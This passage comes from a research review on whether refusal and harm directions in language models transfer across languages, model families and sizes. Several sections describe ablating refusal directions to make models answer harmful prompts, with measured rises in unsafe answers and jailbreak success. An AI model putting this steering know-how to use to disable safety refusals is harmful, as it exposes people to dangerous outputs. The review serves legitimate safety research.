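| English | 99.8% (1.0) | 99.8% (1.0) | 97.7% (0.8) | 99.1% (0.9) |
| Belarusian | 93.2% (0.9) | 95.5% (0.9) | 89.5% (0.1) | 96.5% (0.6) |
| Bashkir | 5.9% (0.0) | 43.9% (0.3) | 72.2% (−1.3) | 84.6% (−0.9) |
| Tajik | 33.2% (0.3) | 71.9% (0.6) | 88.6% (0.1) | 92.0% (0.0) |

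The English direction removed most of the remaining refusals in every language, including the two in which the model seldom refuses. The Belarusian direction worked well in English and Belarusian, and moderately well in Tajik. The Bashkir and Tajik directions had little or no useful effect in either of those two languages.

Ivanova concludes that directions from strongly misaligned languages don't reliably control refusal in any language. That is fair for the Bashkir direction, but it understates the effect of the Tajik one, which raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%. A comparison with random directions would show whether the increase came from a weak refusal signal or from general disruption of the model.

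Adding the English direction reduced compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. So the model can refuse in both languages, but a harmful prompt alone usually isn't enough to make it do so.

The Bashkir direction may also come from the wrong layer. At layer 30, where Ivanova compared the languages, it was almost perpendicular to the English direction, with a cosine similarity of about −0.01. Its similarity to English peaked at around layers 35 to 40, while Tajik's peaked at around layers 20 to 25. A Bashkir direction taken from the later layers might therefore work better, though greater similarity to English doesn't guarantee that.

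These results come from one model and three languages. Ivanova could only partly check the machine translations, using fluent Russian and some background in Turkish and Persian. These languages helped most with Belarusian and Tajik, and least with Bashkir, which gave the most surprising results.

### Recognising harm in low-resource languages

A model that answers a harmful request in Bashkir may have failed to recognise the harm, or may have recognised it but not refused. Wang and colleagues lean towards the first explanation. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) argue for the second in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and tested models from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families. The models refused an average of 87.9% of harmful prompts in ten high-resource languages, but only 43.9% in six low-resource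 ones.

Aziz and colleagues computed a single harm direction from the ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in the other languages. AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages, including several cases where the model seldom refused. The direction also had a causal effect on refusal, since removing it from the high-resource languages reduced refusals to nearly zero in Qwen and to below 15% in the other two models.

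High AUROC and low refusal can occur together because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the toy model refuses any prompt that scores above 4.5, which includes all three harmful prompts. If switching to another language reduces every score by 3, the harmful prompts score 3.4, 4.8 and 3.8. They still score above the harmless prompts, so AUROC remains 1.0, but the model now refuses only one of the three.

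The real models showed this kind of shift. Harmful prompts in low-resource languages had lower average scores than those in high-resource languages, and adding the harm direction restored many refusals. Aziz and colleagues then trained a small classifier on high-resource prompts plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language, and used its output to either add or remove the harm direction for each request. The average gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts grew from 34 to 54.5 percentage points.

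A shifted score does not explain every failure. In Qwen, the classifier had correctly flagged about two thirds of the harmful requests that still got an answer. The model answered these even though the method had added the direction.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, object that PolyRefuse makes harm too easy to detect, because its harmless prompts look nothing like its harmful ones. They trained probes on English prompts and tested them unchanged in nine other languages. With AdvBench and Alpaca prompts, AUROC in Qwen2.5 7B was at least 0.977 in every language. They then used XSTest, which pairs unsafe requests with safe ones of similar wording. AUROC fell only from 1.000 to 0.993 in French, but from 0.991 to 0.786 in Swahili, from 0.998 to 0.791 in Telugu and from 0.977 to 0.561, close to chance, in Amharic. Results were similar in Aya Expanse,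 another multilingual model.

The paper describes both parts of its XSTest data as safe in one passage, which would make the test meaningless. This is probably a mistake, because the prompt counts match XSTest's 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts.

Poor translation is a more serious concern. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and found that the Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese translations were almost equal in quality. Yet AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, compared with 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. This suggests that translation quality doesn't explain the larger drop in Telugu, but back-translation can miss the errors that matter most here. Many of XSTest's safe prompts depend on an English double meaning, as in a question about killing a computer process. A literal translation might sound violent in Telugu and still translate back into the original English.

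The tokenizer may also contribute. Qwen's tokenizer produces about eight Telugu tokens for each word of the English original, which may spread a request's meaning across many positions. With only nine languages, Balani and Panda could not separate this effect from that of having little training text.

It is also somewhat unclear what their probes detect. The probes read the activation at the end of the chat template, where Zhao and colleagues found that prompts group mainly by whether the model is about to refuse. A low score in Amharic could therefore partly reflect a failure to refuse as well as a failure to represent harm.

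The two studies are compatible if models retain a coarse distinction between dangerous and ordinary requests in low-resource languages but lose the finer one between dangerous requests and harmless ones that resemble them. The coarse distinction may be enough to restore many refusals, but it is weak evidence that the model has the same concept of harm in Amharic as in English.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil et al., 2026) found even less transfer. Native speakers of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili corrected machine translations of harmful questions, then wrote a second version of each in more natural local language. For each language, the researchers computed the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts and measured how far it extended along the English refusal direction, as a fraction of that direction's length.

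In Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5 models with seven or eight billion parameters, this share was below 10% for every language except Swahili in Llama, where it was about 27%. The cosine similarity between the English and Swahili directions in Llama was 0.46, while every other cosine with English was between −0.15 and 0.15. The literal and localised versions gave nearly identical directions, with cosines of at least 0.95, so unnatural translation does not explain the poor match with English.

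These results are hard to reconcile with those of Aziz and colleagues. A high AUROC is possible with a small positive cosine, but the cosines for Swahili and literal Amharic in Qwen2.5 were slightly negative, which should make harmful prompts score lower than harmless ones on average. Both studies examined Qwen2.5 at nearly the same depth, so the disagreement more likely comes from their prompts. AdvBench consists of blunt commands, while Oppong and colleagues used questions.

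Oppong and colleagues attribute the failures to a gap between understanding a request and refusing it. Mistral, for example, gave a coherent and harmful answer to a question in Swahili, so it must have understood the request. But native speakers found repetition, sudden changes of language and garbled script in many replies. In those cases the model may not have understood the prompt well enough to judge it. The study didn't add or remove any direction, so it can't show why refusals were missing.

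Refusal rates are less reliable in these languages. Aziz and colleagues report that Qwen2.5 7B refused 43.5% of harmful prompts in Yoruba but also 39.8% of harmless ones, so most of its apparent refusals had little to do with harm. Wang and colleagues report a compliance rate for the same model and language which implies that it refused only 26% of harmful prompts. The two studies used different automatic judges, and a judge may count a confused reply as a refusal. Such misclassification could also help explain why refusals seemed to increase in Bashkir when Ivanova removed the Bashkir direction.

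### Why one network might share a direction

The early layers of a multilingual model receive different tokens for a Thai request and its English translation. If the middle layers represent the meaning of both in much the same way, the later layers don't need a separate refusal mechanism for each language. Outside safety research, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), cited by Wang and colleagues, found that language models share representations of grammatical concepts across very different languages.

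The common representation could be neutral between languages, or it could be closer to English. Wang and colleagues also cite Wendler and colleagues (2024) for evidence that models trained mainly on English often use English as an internal pivot. On that account, the middle layers convert a Thai request into something like its English equivalent, and the refusal mechanism responds to that.

If English is the pivot, directions from other languages should be imperfect copies of the English one, and English should be the best source. The results of Wang and colleagues can't test this well because most of their source languages already perform near the ceiling. Ivanova's results fit the prediction. Even in Belarusian, the English direction raised compliance to 99.8%, compared with 95.5% for the Belarusian direction. But the English direction could also work better because the model separates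 harmful prompts from harmless ones more cleanly in English, so this is not strong evidence for a pivot.

A shared refusal mechanism would also explain why safety training in one language affects others. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) started with two Llama models whose refusals other developers had disabled. They trained each model to prefer refusals, using pairs of replies in which one refused and the other was harmful. Training on English pairs alone reduced the average share of harmful answers across 12 European languages from 59.4% to 2.5% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 67.9% to 5.1% in the 70-billion-parameter one.

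Transfer was less complete in some languages. After training in English, the larger model still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of Slovenian prompts, compared with 1.5% after training in all 12 languages. Transfer was also weaker from Latvian to English than from English to Latvian. After training only in Latvian, the smaller model gave harmful answers to 35% of English prompts, compared with 6% of Latvian prompts after training only in English.

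The experiment shows that English training can restore refusal across languages, but English training alone might not have created it. Both models had learned to refuse before other developers disabled that behaviour, so the English examples may have revived an old mechanism. Krasnodębska and colleagues also found that after English training the smaller model often stopped replying in the language of the prompt, especially in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian.

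A simple calculation shows how one shared mechanism can produce such uneven transfer between directions. Suppose refusal in every language depends on a single unit direction r. In each language, the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts has length s along r and length n in a perpendicular direction that reflects wording, topic or noise. Ablating the resulting direction removes this share of any activation's component along r:

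$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + n^2}$$

If English has s = 5 and n = 1, its direction removes 25/26, or 96%, of the component along r, whatever the language of the prompt. If Bashkir has s = 0.5 and n = 5, its direction removes only about 1%, so the English direction removes far more of it even on Bashkir prompts.

We would expect small values of s in languages where harmful prompts barely move the model towards refusal. Scarce training text or safety training that covers few languages could cause this. The calculation does not explain some results, including the apparent rise in Bashkir refusals and the different layers at which the Bashkir and Tajik directions best match English.

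### Other value concepts

Refusal depends heavily on post-training, so it is useful to know whether concepts such as fairness or truthfulness also transfer between languages. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, studied seven concepts: commonsense morality, deontology (the view that some acts are duties regardless of their results), utilitarianism (which judges acts by the total welfare they produce), fairness, truthfulness, toxicity and harmfulness. They used Google Translate to translate English datasets for these concepts into 15 other languages.

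The models came from three families. Llama 2 was trained mostly on English text, Qwen mostly on English and Chinese, and BLOOMZ on a more even mixture of languages. For each concept and language, Xu and colleagues computed an average difference between contrasting texts. They then used this difference as a direction to score new pairs of texts, and measured how often the correct text in each pair scored higher, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

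For the largest BLOOMZ model, accuracy averaged over the seven concepts was above 81% in 10 of the 12 languages in its training data. Even the smallest BLOOMZ model reached about 65% in Chichewa, which made up 0.00007% of its training text. So the models could distinguish value concepts to some extent in languages they had seen very little of.

In the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, however, the English directions for these concepts were relatively distinct from those of other languages, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the dominance of English in its training. They tested transfer by checking whether a direction from one language classified texts in a second language at least as accurately as the second language's own direction did. Between high-resource and low-resource languages, transfer typically worked only one way. They could also change a model's value-related behaviour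 in other languages by steering with directions from its dominant language.

This one-way pattern resembles the later results on refusal, although it appeared in older models and across a wider range of concepts. That makes uneven transfer less likely to be peculiar to refusal training. However, Xu and colleagues report many of their results as averages over the seven concepts, which could hide considerable differences between them, since harmfulness and toxicity are much closer to ordinary safety training than deontology is.

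### One network and translated English prompts

Transfer between languages is little evidence that separately trained models would arrive at the same concept of harm. Each model processes all 14 languages in PolyRefuse with the same layers and weights. Reusing one refusal mechanism is efficient, because a separate one for each language would use up capacity and need its own training examples. A direction that works in both German and Thai therefore shows only that the model reuses it across those languages.

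Wang and colleagues found that directions transferred between languages in every model family they tested, so sharing across languages within a model seems to be common. But they always applied a direction to the model it came from, so testing several models gives little evidence that different models represent harm in the same way. Each model could have its own representation of harm and use it for all its languages.

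The prompts also limit what transfer can show about values. PolyRefuse uses the same prompts in every language, all of them originally English requests that English-speaking researchers had selected as harmful. One of the prompts that Ivanova translated into Bashkir and Tajik is a request for a defamatory article about an American president. Transfer on such prompts shows that the model applies one set of judgements consistently across languages, whether or not speakers of the other languages would share them.

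Translation can also miss differences in how people express harm. In *Lost in Translation?*, Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested three large models with translated prompts and found that attacks succeeded much more often in Indic languages, especially when the prompts had adversarial syntax. Context-dependent harms transferred more moderately. The paper describes translated benchmarks as a necessary but insufficient first step.

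The localised prompts of Oppong and colleagues are better in this respect because native speakers rewrote them. But the speakers deliberately kept the harmful intent of each question, so the prompts test whether a model recognises a familiar harm in local language, not whether it recognises a harm that only some cultures consider serious. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this problem but do not address it, noting that some cultures associate duty mainly with individual responsibility and others with social obligations.

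A more direct test would use requests that communities judge differently. Insulting the monarch is a serious crime in Thailand, while mocking a king or queen is ordinary satire in many other countries. Thai annotators and annotators elsewhere could label the same requests about royalty, and researchers could compare the directions found from each set of labels. Some data for this already exists. Krasnodębska and colleagues describe a collection of adversarial prompts by Aakanksha and colleagues (2024), in which people labelled requests in eight languages and distinguished "global" harms from "local" ones. If the English direction also separated the requests that only Thai annotators considered harmful from harmless ones, that would be evidence of a concept broader than the judgements in the English prompts. If it failed on those requests but still worked on bomb-making and fraud, the shared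 direction would cover only the harms that both groups agree on.

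## Does a direction found in one model family work in another?

A refusal direction from one model family often works in another, but only after researchers convert it into the second model's activation space. The evidence is fairly good for Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Microsoft's Phi, and for a few models that are not transformers. Google's Gemma matches the others much less well. However, the most detailed experiments on refusal used harmful prompts to set up the conversion, which may have produced part of the match.

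### Copying a direction unchanged

In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) found that a refusal direction from LLaDA 8B did not work reliably in Llama 3 8B. LLaDA is a diffusion language model, which starts with a reply made of blanks and fills them in over many steps, while Llama writes one token after another. Within a diffusion model trained on English and Chinese, the refusal direction transferred strongly between the two languages. They concluded that the representation of safety depends on a model's architecture.

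The failure doesn't support that conclusion. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) point out in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* that the direction was applied to Llama without an alignment map, so it would probably have failed even if both models represented harm in the same way. Among their own models, an unmapped refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.01 with the target model's own.

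### Linear maps and rotations

The simplest alignment map from model A to model B is a matrix M and an offset b that predict B's activation on a text from A's activation on the same text:

$$h_B \approx M h_A + b$$

When both models have 4,096 numbers per activation, M has almost 17 million entries, far more than a few thousand texts can determine. Researchers therefore use ridge regression, which penalises large entries in M as well as prediction errors.

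A steering direction v is a difference between activations, so the offset cancels and the direction becomes Mv in the new model. Probes need a different rule, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, explain. To score one of B's activations with A's probe w, we first carry the activation back into A with a reverse map N:

$$w \cdot (N h_B) = (N^{\top} w) \cdot h_B$$

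The probe in B's space is therefore Nᵀw. A linear map can send the same vector to different places depending on whether we treat it as a steering direction or a probe.

A rotation is a stricter kind of map. It preserves every length and every angle, so it can turn the space but cannot stretch or squash it, and for a rotation the two rules agree. Finding the best one is known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem. If the columns of X and Y hold the two models' activations for the same texts, the task is to find

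$$\min_{R} \; \|R X - Y\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad R^{\top} R = I$$

For the earlier toy model and its rotated copy, the best-fitting rotation is the quarter turn. If one real model merged two properties that the other kept apart, no rotation would fit well.

Restricting the mapping to rotations seems to make steering only slightly less faithful. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) builds a shared library of concepts that researchers can use to steer other models. On the paper's measure of faithful steering, concept directions passed through a rotation scored 5.6 points lower on average than the target model's own directions.

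### How a map can produce the match

A flexible map can make a direction appear to transfer when it hasn't. Suppose a linear map between two toy models sends the point (x, y) to (3x + 3y, 0.5x − 0.5y), and the target's refusal direction is horizontal. The perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (3, 0.5) and (3, −0.5), both within 10 degrees of horizontal. Adding either mapped direction would cause refusals in the target, even if only one of the original directions was related to refusal in the source.

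Fitting the map on harmful and harmless prompts makes it more likely that even an unrelated source direction will map close to the target's refusal direction. The difference between the two groups of prompts may then be the largest difference among the target's activations, and the regression will reproduce it from anything in the source that correlates with it. In Bosco and Srinivasan's linear maps, random source directions had cosines of up to 0.515 with the target's refusal direction after mapping, a value that could otherwise be mistaken for strong evidence of transfer.

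A rotation cannot do this to many directions at once, because it keeps perpendicular directions perpendicular. If it carries the source's refusal direction onto the target's, a random direction will almost always land far away. But some rotation can carry any single direction onto any other, and a rotation in 4,096 dimensions has more than eight million adjustable angles. Bosco and Srinivasan therefore overstate the limit when they write that a rotation "has no freedom to synthesize a direction".

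A refusal direction can appear to transfer between two models even if their representations share nothing except a separation between harmful and harmless prompts. A rotation fitted on those prompts could line up the two sets of clusters without any deeper similarity between the models. A map fitted on ordinary text gives stronger evidence, because the fitting provides little information about where the target model represents harm. If that map still matches the harm direction in one model to the harm direction in the other, the two models must relate harm to other content in similar ways.

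### Models that are not transformers

Bosco and Srinivasan fitted their maps on harmful and harmless prompts, but they tested transfer between unusually different models. The transformers were Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which combine information from different tokens through a mechanism called attention. Falcon-Mamba 7B is a state-space model. It has no attention and instead reads the tokens in order, updating an internal summary of what it has read. RWKV-6 uses a different recurrent update, and Zamba2 7B combines attention with state-space layers.

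They first checked whether Falcon-Mamba's activations carry information about harm beyond the wording of the prompts. They built pairs of harmful and benign prompts from the same sentence templates, with actions of similar length. A probe that used only surface features of the prompts had an AUROC of 0.54, close to chance, while a probe on Falcon-Mamba's activations scored 0.99. This controls for wording better than most studies of harm directions do. It does not show transfer, though, because the probe was trained and tested on the same model.

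Probes carried over from Llama to Falcon-Mamba by a rotation scored 1.00 on matched prompts. Falcon-Mamba's own probes also scored 1.00, so this test could not show whether either set was better. For a harder test, Bosco and Srinivasan divided the unsafe prompts in XSTest into eight categories. They fitted the probes and the rotation on seven categories at a time and tested them on the eighth. On discrimination, the hardest category, the carried-over probe scored 0.75 and Falcon-Mamba's own scored 0.78. Both averaged 0.95 over all eight categories.

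As a control, they fitted the rotation on mismatched pairs, in which the two activations came from different prompts. The AUROC of the transferred probe fell to 0.33. Correct pairing is therefore necessary, but what the result shows depends on how the pairs were mismatched. If harmful prompts were paired with harmless ones, the rotation lost even the information about which group was which. Shuffling prompts only within each group would be a stricter control. If the probe still transferred, the rotation would need only the group labels and no finer agreement between the models.

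Bosco and Srinivasan also point out that the carried-over probe did well and badly on the same categories as the target's own probe, with a correlation of 0.99. They argue that this rules out a map that merely found the target's refusal direction, because such a map would not contain information about which categories are hard. But two nearly parallel probes give nearly the same scores to the same prompts, so they will fail on the same categories however the map was obtained.

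The causal test was to remove the transferred direction while the target model answered harmful prompts, and count the answers that a safety classifier labeled unsafe. The table gives the results for directions transferred with a rotation.

| Target | Source | No intervention | Carried-over direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | Llama | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
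| Falcon-Mamba | Mistral | 10.5% | 45.0% | 9.5% |
| RWKV-6 | Llama | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, state-space site | Llama | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention site | Llama | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

Removing Falcon-Mamba's own direction raised the share of unsafe answers to 41.5%, and removing the Llama direction had about the same effect. The replies stayed coherent, so the increase did not come from garbled text. This is strong evidence that the Llama direction controls refusal in Falcon-Mamba, even though the two models have very different architectures.

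The result for RWKV-6 is weaker because removing a random direction also raised unsafe answers about tenfold, so much of the effect may come from disturbing the model at a sensitive point. The gap of 22 percentage points between the tested direction and the random one is still larger than chance would explain over 300 prompts. At Zamba2's attention site, the gap was too small to be conclusive.

The size of the effect in RWKV-6 also depends on how replies are judged. The model often apologised and then complied, and a simpler check that looked for refusal phrases near the start of each reply counted many of these replies as refusals. By that measure, removing the transferred direction led to compliance in 28.3% of cases, compared with 0.7% for removing a random direction.

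After mapping each random control direction, Bosco and Srinivasan removed any component along the target's refusal direction. The controls are therefore a fair test of whether disturbing the model makes it less safe, but they cannot show whether the map pushes unrelated directions towards refusal. This limitation matters more for the linear maps than for the rotations. The rotations are not perfectly rigid either, because Bosco and Srinivasan first put the dimensions of each model on a common scale, which can stretch the space along individual axes.

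Linear maps transferred refusal directions both ways between the models in three pairs. Removing a direction mapped from Falcon-Mamba raised Llama's rate of unsafe answers from 2.5% to 79.0%, compared with 50.5% when Llama's own direction was removed and 8.0% when a random one was. Mapping the direction from Falcon-Mamba to Mistral with a rotation gave no usable result, because only 3% of the replies were coherent. The causal evidence for rotations therefore covers only transfer from transformers to other architectures.

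Adding a direction gave less consistent results. In Falcon-Mamba, adding a mapped Llama direction cut the success rate of adversarial prompts from 97.0% to 28.5%. Adding mapped directions to the transformers helped little. Bosco and Srinivasan attribute this to where in the network they added the directions, since the transformers' own directions were also less effective there.

Codestral-Mamba 7B, a code model, separated harmful from benign prompts with an AUROC of 1.00 but rarely refused the harmful ones. Steering did not make it refuse at any strength that left its output intact. This fits the earlier suggestion that refusal depends on a developer's post-training in a way that recognising harm does not.

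Carrying over a direction from another model can also help when there are few labelled prompts for the new one. Bosco and Srinivasan built two harm detectors for Falcon-Mamba, each with the same number of labelled prompts, between 4 and 64. They used the prompts to fit a map that carried over Llama's direction for one detector, and to compute a new direction for the other. On a category of harm not used to build either detector, with false alarms held at 5%, the carried-over direction caught 74.2% of harmful prompts and the new one caught 62.8%.

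The comparison favours the direction carried over from Llama in one respect, because that direction came from many more labelled prompts. But this imbalance also exists in practice, where a well-studied model is already available. The carried-over direction had no advantage on familiar kinds of harm, so it seems to help by covering kinds of harm that a few new examples miss.

### Maps fitted on ordinary text

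Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B on neutral text, which avoids the problem of fitting on the concept itself. They then used the maps to transfer directions for truthfulness and sentiment from one model to another. A transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. For example, if the target's own probe had an AUROC of 0.90, the transferred one would score between 0.82 and 0.86.

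Steering transferred less well than detection. Sadeghi and Becker adjusted the strength of each direction so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the transferred difference in means kept a smaller share of its effect than the transferred probe. But nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria they had set in advance. The study gives a reason to expect detection to transfer better than steering, but it doesn't firmly establish this, and neither of the concepts it tested was harm.

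*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fitted a rotation on one set of concepts and, as another safeguard, tested it on others whose words shared no stems with the first set. It also compared the rotation with random directions and a shuffled rotation. A study of harm could use the same design by fitting the rotation on hundreds of concepts unrelated to harm or safety.

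Maps also differ in how they pair layers. Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, fitted a map between a single layer in each model. They judged the map by its effect on behaviour, for example by replacing one of the target model's activations with the mapped version and measuring how much the next-token predictions changed. Bosco and Srinivasan credit this work with showing that steering directions transfer between models of the same architecture through a learned map.

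Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, dropped the assumption that each layer has a single counterpart. Their method first builds a mixture of the source's layers for each target layer ℓ:

$$\tilde{x}_\ell = \sum_j \alpha_{\ell j}\, x_j$$

The weights α are positive, add up to 1 and vary with the prompt. For example, the mixture for layer 10 of the target might be 20% layer 11 of the source, 50% layer 12 and 30% layer 13. A small network then converts the mixture into the target's activation space.

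Sudakov and colleagues trained maps for 42 ordered pairs of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with one to eight billion parameters. They used about a thousand general conversations and no refusal data. To test a map, they converted an activation and checked whether the closest activation in the target model came from the same prompt. Between models of similar size, the prompts matched 83% of the time, compared with 73% when they paired layers by relative depth. The improvement was largest between models from different families. Restricting each target layer to one source layer made the results worse.

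They then used the maps to carry refusal directions between models, and tested the mapped directions by suppressing refusals on three sets of harmful prompts. On all three sets, their method had a larger effect than every other map they tried. Because the maps were fitted on general conversations, this is better evidence that the models share a relation between refusal and other content than the same result with maps fitted on harmful prompts would be. But the averages combine model pairs from different families with pairs from the same family, where transfer should be easier. The maps are also flexible, so a comparison with mapped random directions would make the result more convincing.

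Cristofano's *Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs* (2026), a single-author preprint, also reports transferring refusal interventions between models.

### Describing a direction by its anchors

Another approach avoids fitting a map between models. Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, describe each direction by its relation to a fixed set of prompts, which they call anchors. They run every anchor through a model, subtract the average anchor activation and scale each result to length 1. A direction's anchor coordinates are its cosines with these vectors:

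$$u_i = \cos(v, z_i), \qquad i = 1, \dots, N$$

We can compare a direction from a model with 3,584 numbers per activation to one from a model with 5,120, because each becomes a list of N cosines. Rotating a model's whole space doesn't change these cosines, because it leaves every angle unchanged.

Suppose there are three anchors: a recipe, a threat and a sum. In model A, the refusal direction has cosines of −0.2, 0.7 and −0.5 with them. In model B the cosines are −0.1, 0.7 and −0.6. The similarity of the two lists is

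$$\frac{(-0.2)(-0.1) + (0.7)(0.7) + (-0.5)(-0.6)}{\sqrt{0.78}\,\sqrt{0.86}} = \frac{0.81}{0.82} \approx 0.99$$

Model C's refusal direction has a cosine of 0.7 with the recipe, 0 with the threat and −0.7 with the third anchor. Relative to these anchors, A's and B's directions agree closely, but the similarity between A's and C's is only 0.24.

To carry the direction into a new model, Kim and Han average the source models' coordinates and use the averages as weights on the new model's own anchor vectors. With the averages from A and B, the new direction is −0.15 times the recipe's vector, plus 0.7 times the threat's, minus 0.55 times the sum's. The new model only has to process the anchors, and nobody has to label harmful prompts for it.

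This reconstruction can only combine anchor vectors, so it loses any part of the original direction that is perpendicular to all of them. With three anchors, it would lose nearly all of the direction. Kim and Han used 300 anchors, which still span fewer than a tenth of the dimensions in most of their models.

### Results for five model families

Kim and Han compared Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Mistral 7B, Phi-4 and Gemma 2 on ten contrasts, which they call behavioural axes. These include refusal, toxicity, sentiment, mathematics and two kinds of social bias. They computed the refusal axis as the difference in means between harmful and benign prompts.

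Directions from Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi had a similarity of 0.79 in anchor coordinates, averaged over the ten axes. Refusal was among the most consistent axes, with similarities from 0.87 to 0.94 between the families. Science was much less consistent, with its lowest similarity, 0.41, between Llama and Phi.

Two choices probably raised these figures. Kim and Han selected the layer in each model that made the families most similar, so 0.79 is partly the result of a search. Also, 80 of the 300 anchors came from safety datasets. Suppose that in two models the refusal direction has a cosine of 0.3 with each of those 80 anchors and −0.1 with each of the other 220, plus unrelated variation of about 0.05 for each anchor. The expected similarity is then

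$$\frac{80(0.3)^2 + 220(0.1)^2}{80(0.3)^2 + 220(0.1)^2 + 300(0.05)^2} = \frac{9.4}{10.15} \approx 0.93$$

These two models share only the grouping of anchors into safety and non-safety, yet they match as closely as the real models do. The measured similarities are therefore good evidence that the model families share a coarse distinction between harmful and ordinary prompts, but they provide little evidence about whether the families represent finer distinctions in the same way. Repeating the comparison without the safety anchors would help test this.

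For detection, Kim and Han trained probes on the anchor coordinates of prompts from four families and tested them on the fifth. On refusal, AUROC was 0.93 to 0.97 when the held-out family was Llama, Qwen, Mistral or Phi, and 0.80 when it was Gemma. The four-family average was 0.96 on XSTest. It was 0.81 on JailbreakBench, another set of harmful and benign prompts, where the AUROC for Mistral was only 0.70. Kim and Han note that some of JailbreakBench's benign prompts are borderline, such as a request for a story about heroin use.

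Scores on some other axes are less informative because the two classes of text came from different datasets. For toxicity, the probe separated online comments from news articles with an AUROC of 1.00. For emotion, where both classes came from the same dataset, the AUROC averaged only 0.77 in the four better-matched families. The overall average of 0.95 in these families therefore partly reflects easy comparisons. The refusal score is more credible because its harmful and benign prompts also came from one dataset.

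For the causal test, Kim and Han reconstructed a refusal direction in Mistral from the other four families. They report that refusal rates differed by up to 0.46 between subtracting the direction and adding it. The increase over the unsteered model is smaller, as the table shows.

| Test prompts | No steering | Carried-over direction added | Mistral's own direction added | Random direction added |
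|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 81% | 86% | 89% | 82% |
| JailbreakBench | 33% | 65% | 54% | 47% |
| XSTest | 86% | 100% | 94% | 88% |

On JailbreakBench, a random direction also raised the rate by 14 percentage points, so less than 20 points of the increase are specific to the carried-over direction. Subtraction gave a clearer result on XSTest, where subtracting the carried-over direction lowered the rate from 86% to 54% and subtracting a random one did not change it. The carried-over direction evidently has some causal effect on Mistral.

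Kim and Han suggest that the transferred direction may generalise better than Mistral's own, because it produced higher refusal rates on JailbreakBench and XSTest. With about 100 prompts in each test, an 11-point gap could easily be due to chance. They also define "refusal rate" as the share of replies that a safety classifier labels safe, so an evasive or confused answer counts as a refusal.

### The Gemma exception

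Gemma's directions had an average similarity of only 0.19 to those of the other four families. Gemma differed widely from them on refusal, with similarities between 0.23 and 0.30. It matched them fairly well on mathematics, at about 0.62, but its similarities on factual questions were slightly negative. A probe assigning Gemma's prompts to one of the ten axes was right 16% of the time, compared with 83% on average for the other families and 10% by chance.

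Gemma may represent these concepts differently, or its activation space may have a shape that makes cosines misleading. The second explanation is plausible because Sadeghi and Becker report that, within groups of similar texts, the average variance per dimension was about 0.01 in Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma 3. Scaling all dimensions equally doesn't change a cosine, but a few very large dimensions can dominate it. For example, the vectors (100, 3) and (100, −3) have a cosine of 0.998 although their second entries have opposite signs. If Gemma's activations vary mostly along a few dimensions unrelated to harm, its anchor coordinates will mainly reflect those dimensions.

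Other results suggest that Gemma shares more with the other families than its cosine similarities indicate. Kim and Han's probes trained on Gemma alone had an average AUROC of 0.92 over the ten axes when tested on Mistral, compared with 0.94 for probes trained on Llama alone. Sadeghi and Becker used linear maps, which can rescale dimensions, and transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment between Gemma 3 and the other two models with modest losses.

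Sudakov and colleagues provide some evidence on the other side. Their maps, which don't rely on cosines with anchors, were consistently less accurate for pairs that included Gemma 2 2B, and the correspondence between layers was less clear for those pairs. But they measured how well a map reproduced whole activations, so the lower accuracy may come from parts of Gemma's activation space that have nothing to do with harm.

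Gemma has its own refusal direction, which worked across languages in Wang and colleagues' experiments. How closely it corresponds to the refusal directions of other families remains uncertain. Kim and Han give detailed steering results only for Mistral, so their low cosine similarities for Gemma don't establish that a refusal direction from Llama or Qwen would fail in Gemma.

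## Does a direction found in a small model work in a larger one?

Directions found in a small model have worked in larger models of the same family, up to one with 235 billion parameters. The test on that model concerned a habit of rechecking answers, not refusal. The largest target in the main test of harmful behaviour had 70 billion parameters, and the main test of refusals in words used a target with 9 billion.

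Even if models of every size have a refusal direction, none of those directions may work at another size, so the claim that they transfer needs separate evidence.

### Harm and refusal at each size

Arditi and colleagues found a working refusal direction in every chat model they tried, from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) adds causal evidence from Qwen models of several sizes. In these models, vectors for steering other behaviours also changed how often attacks succeeded. Removing the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction reduced this side effect at every size.

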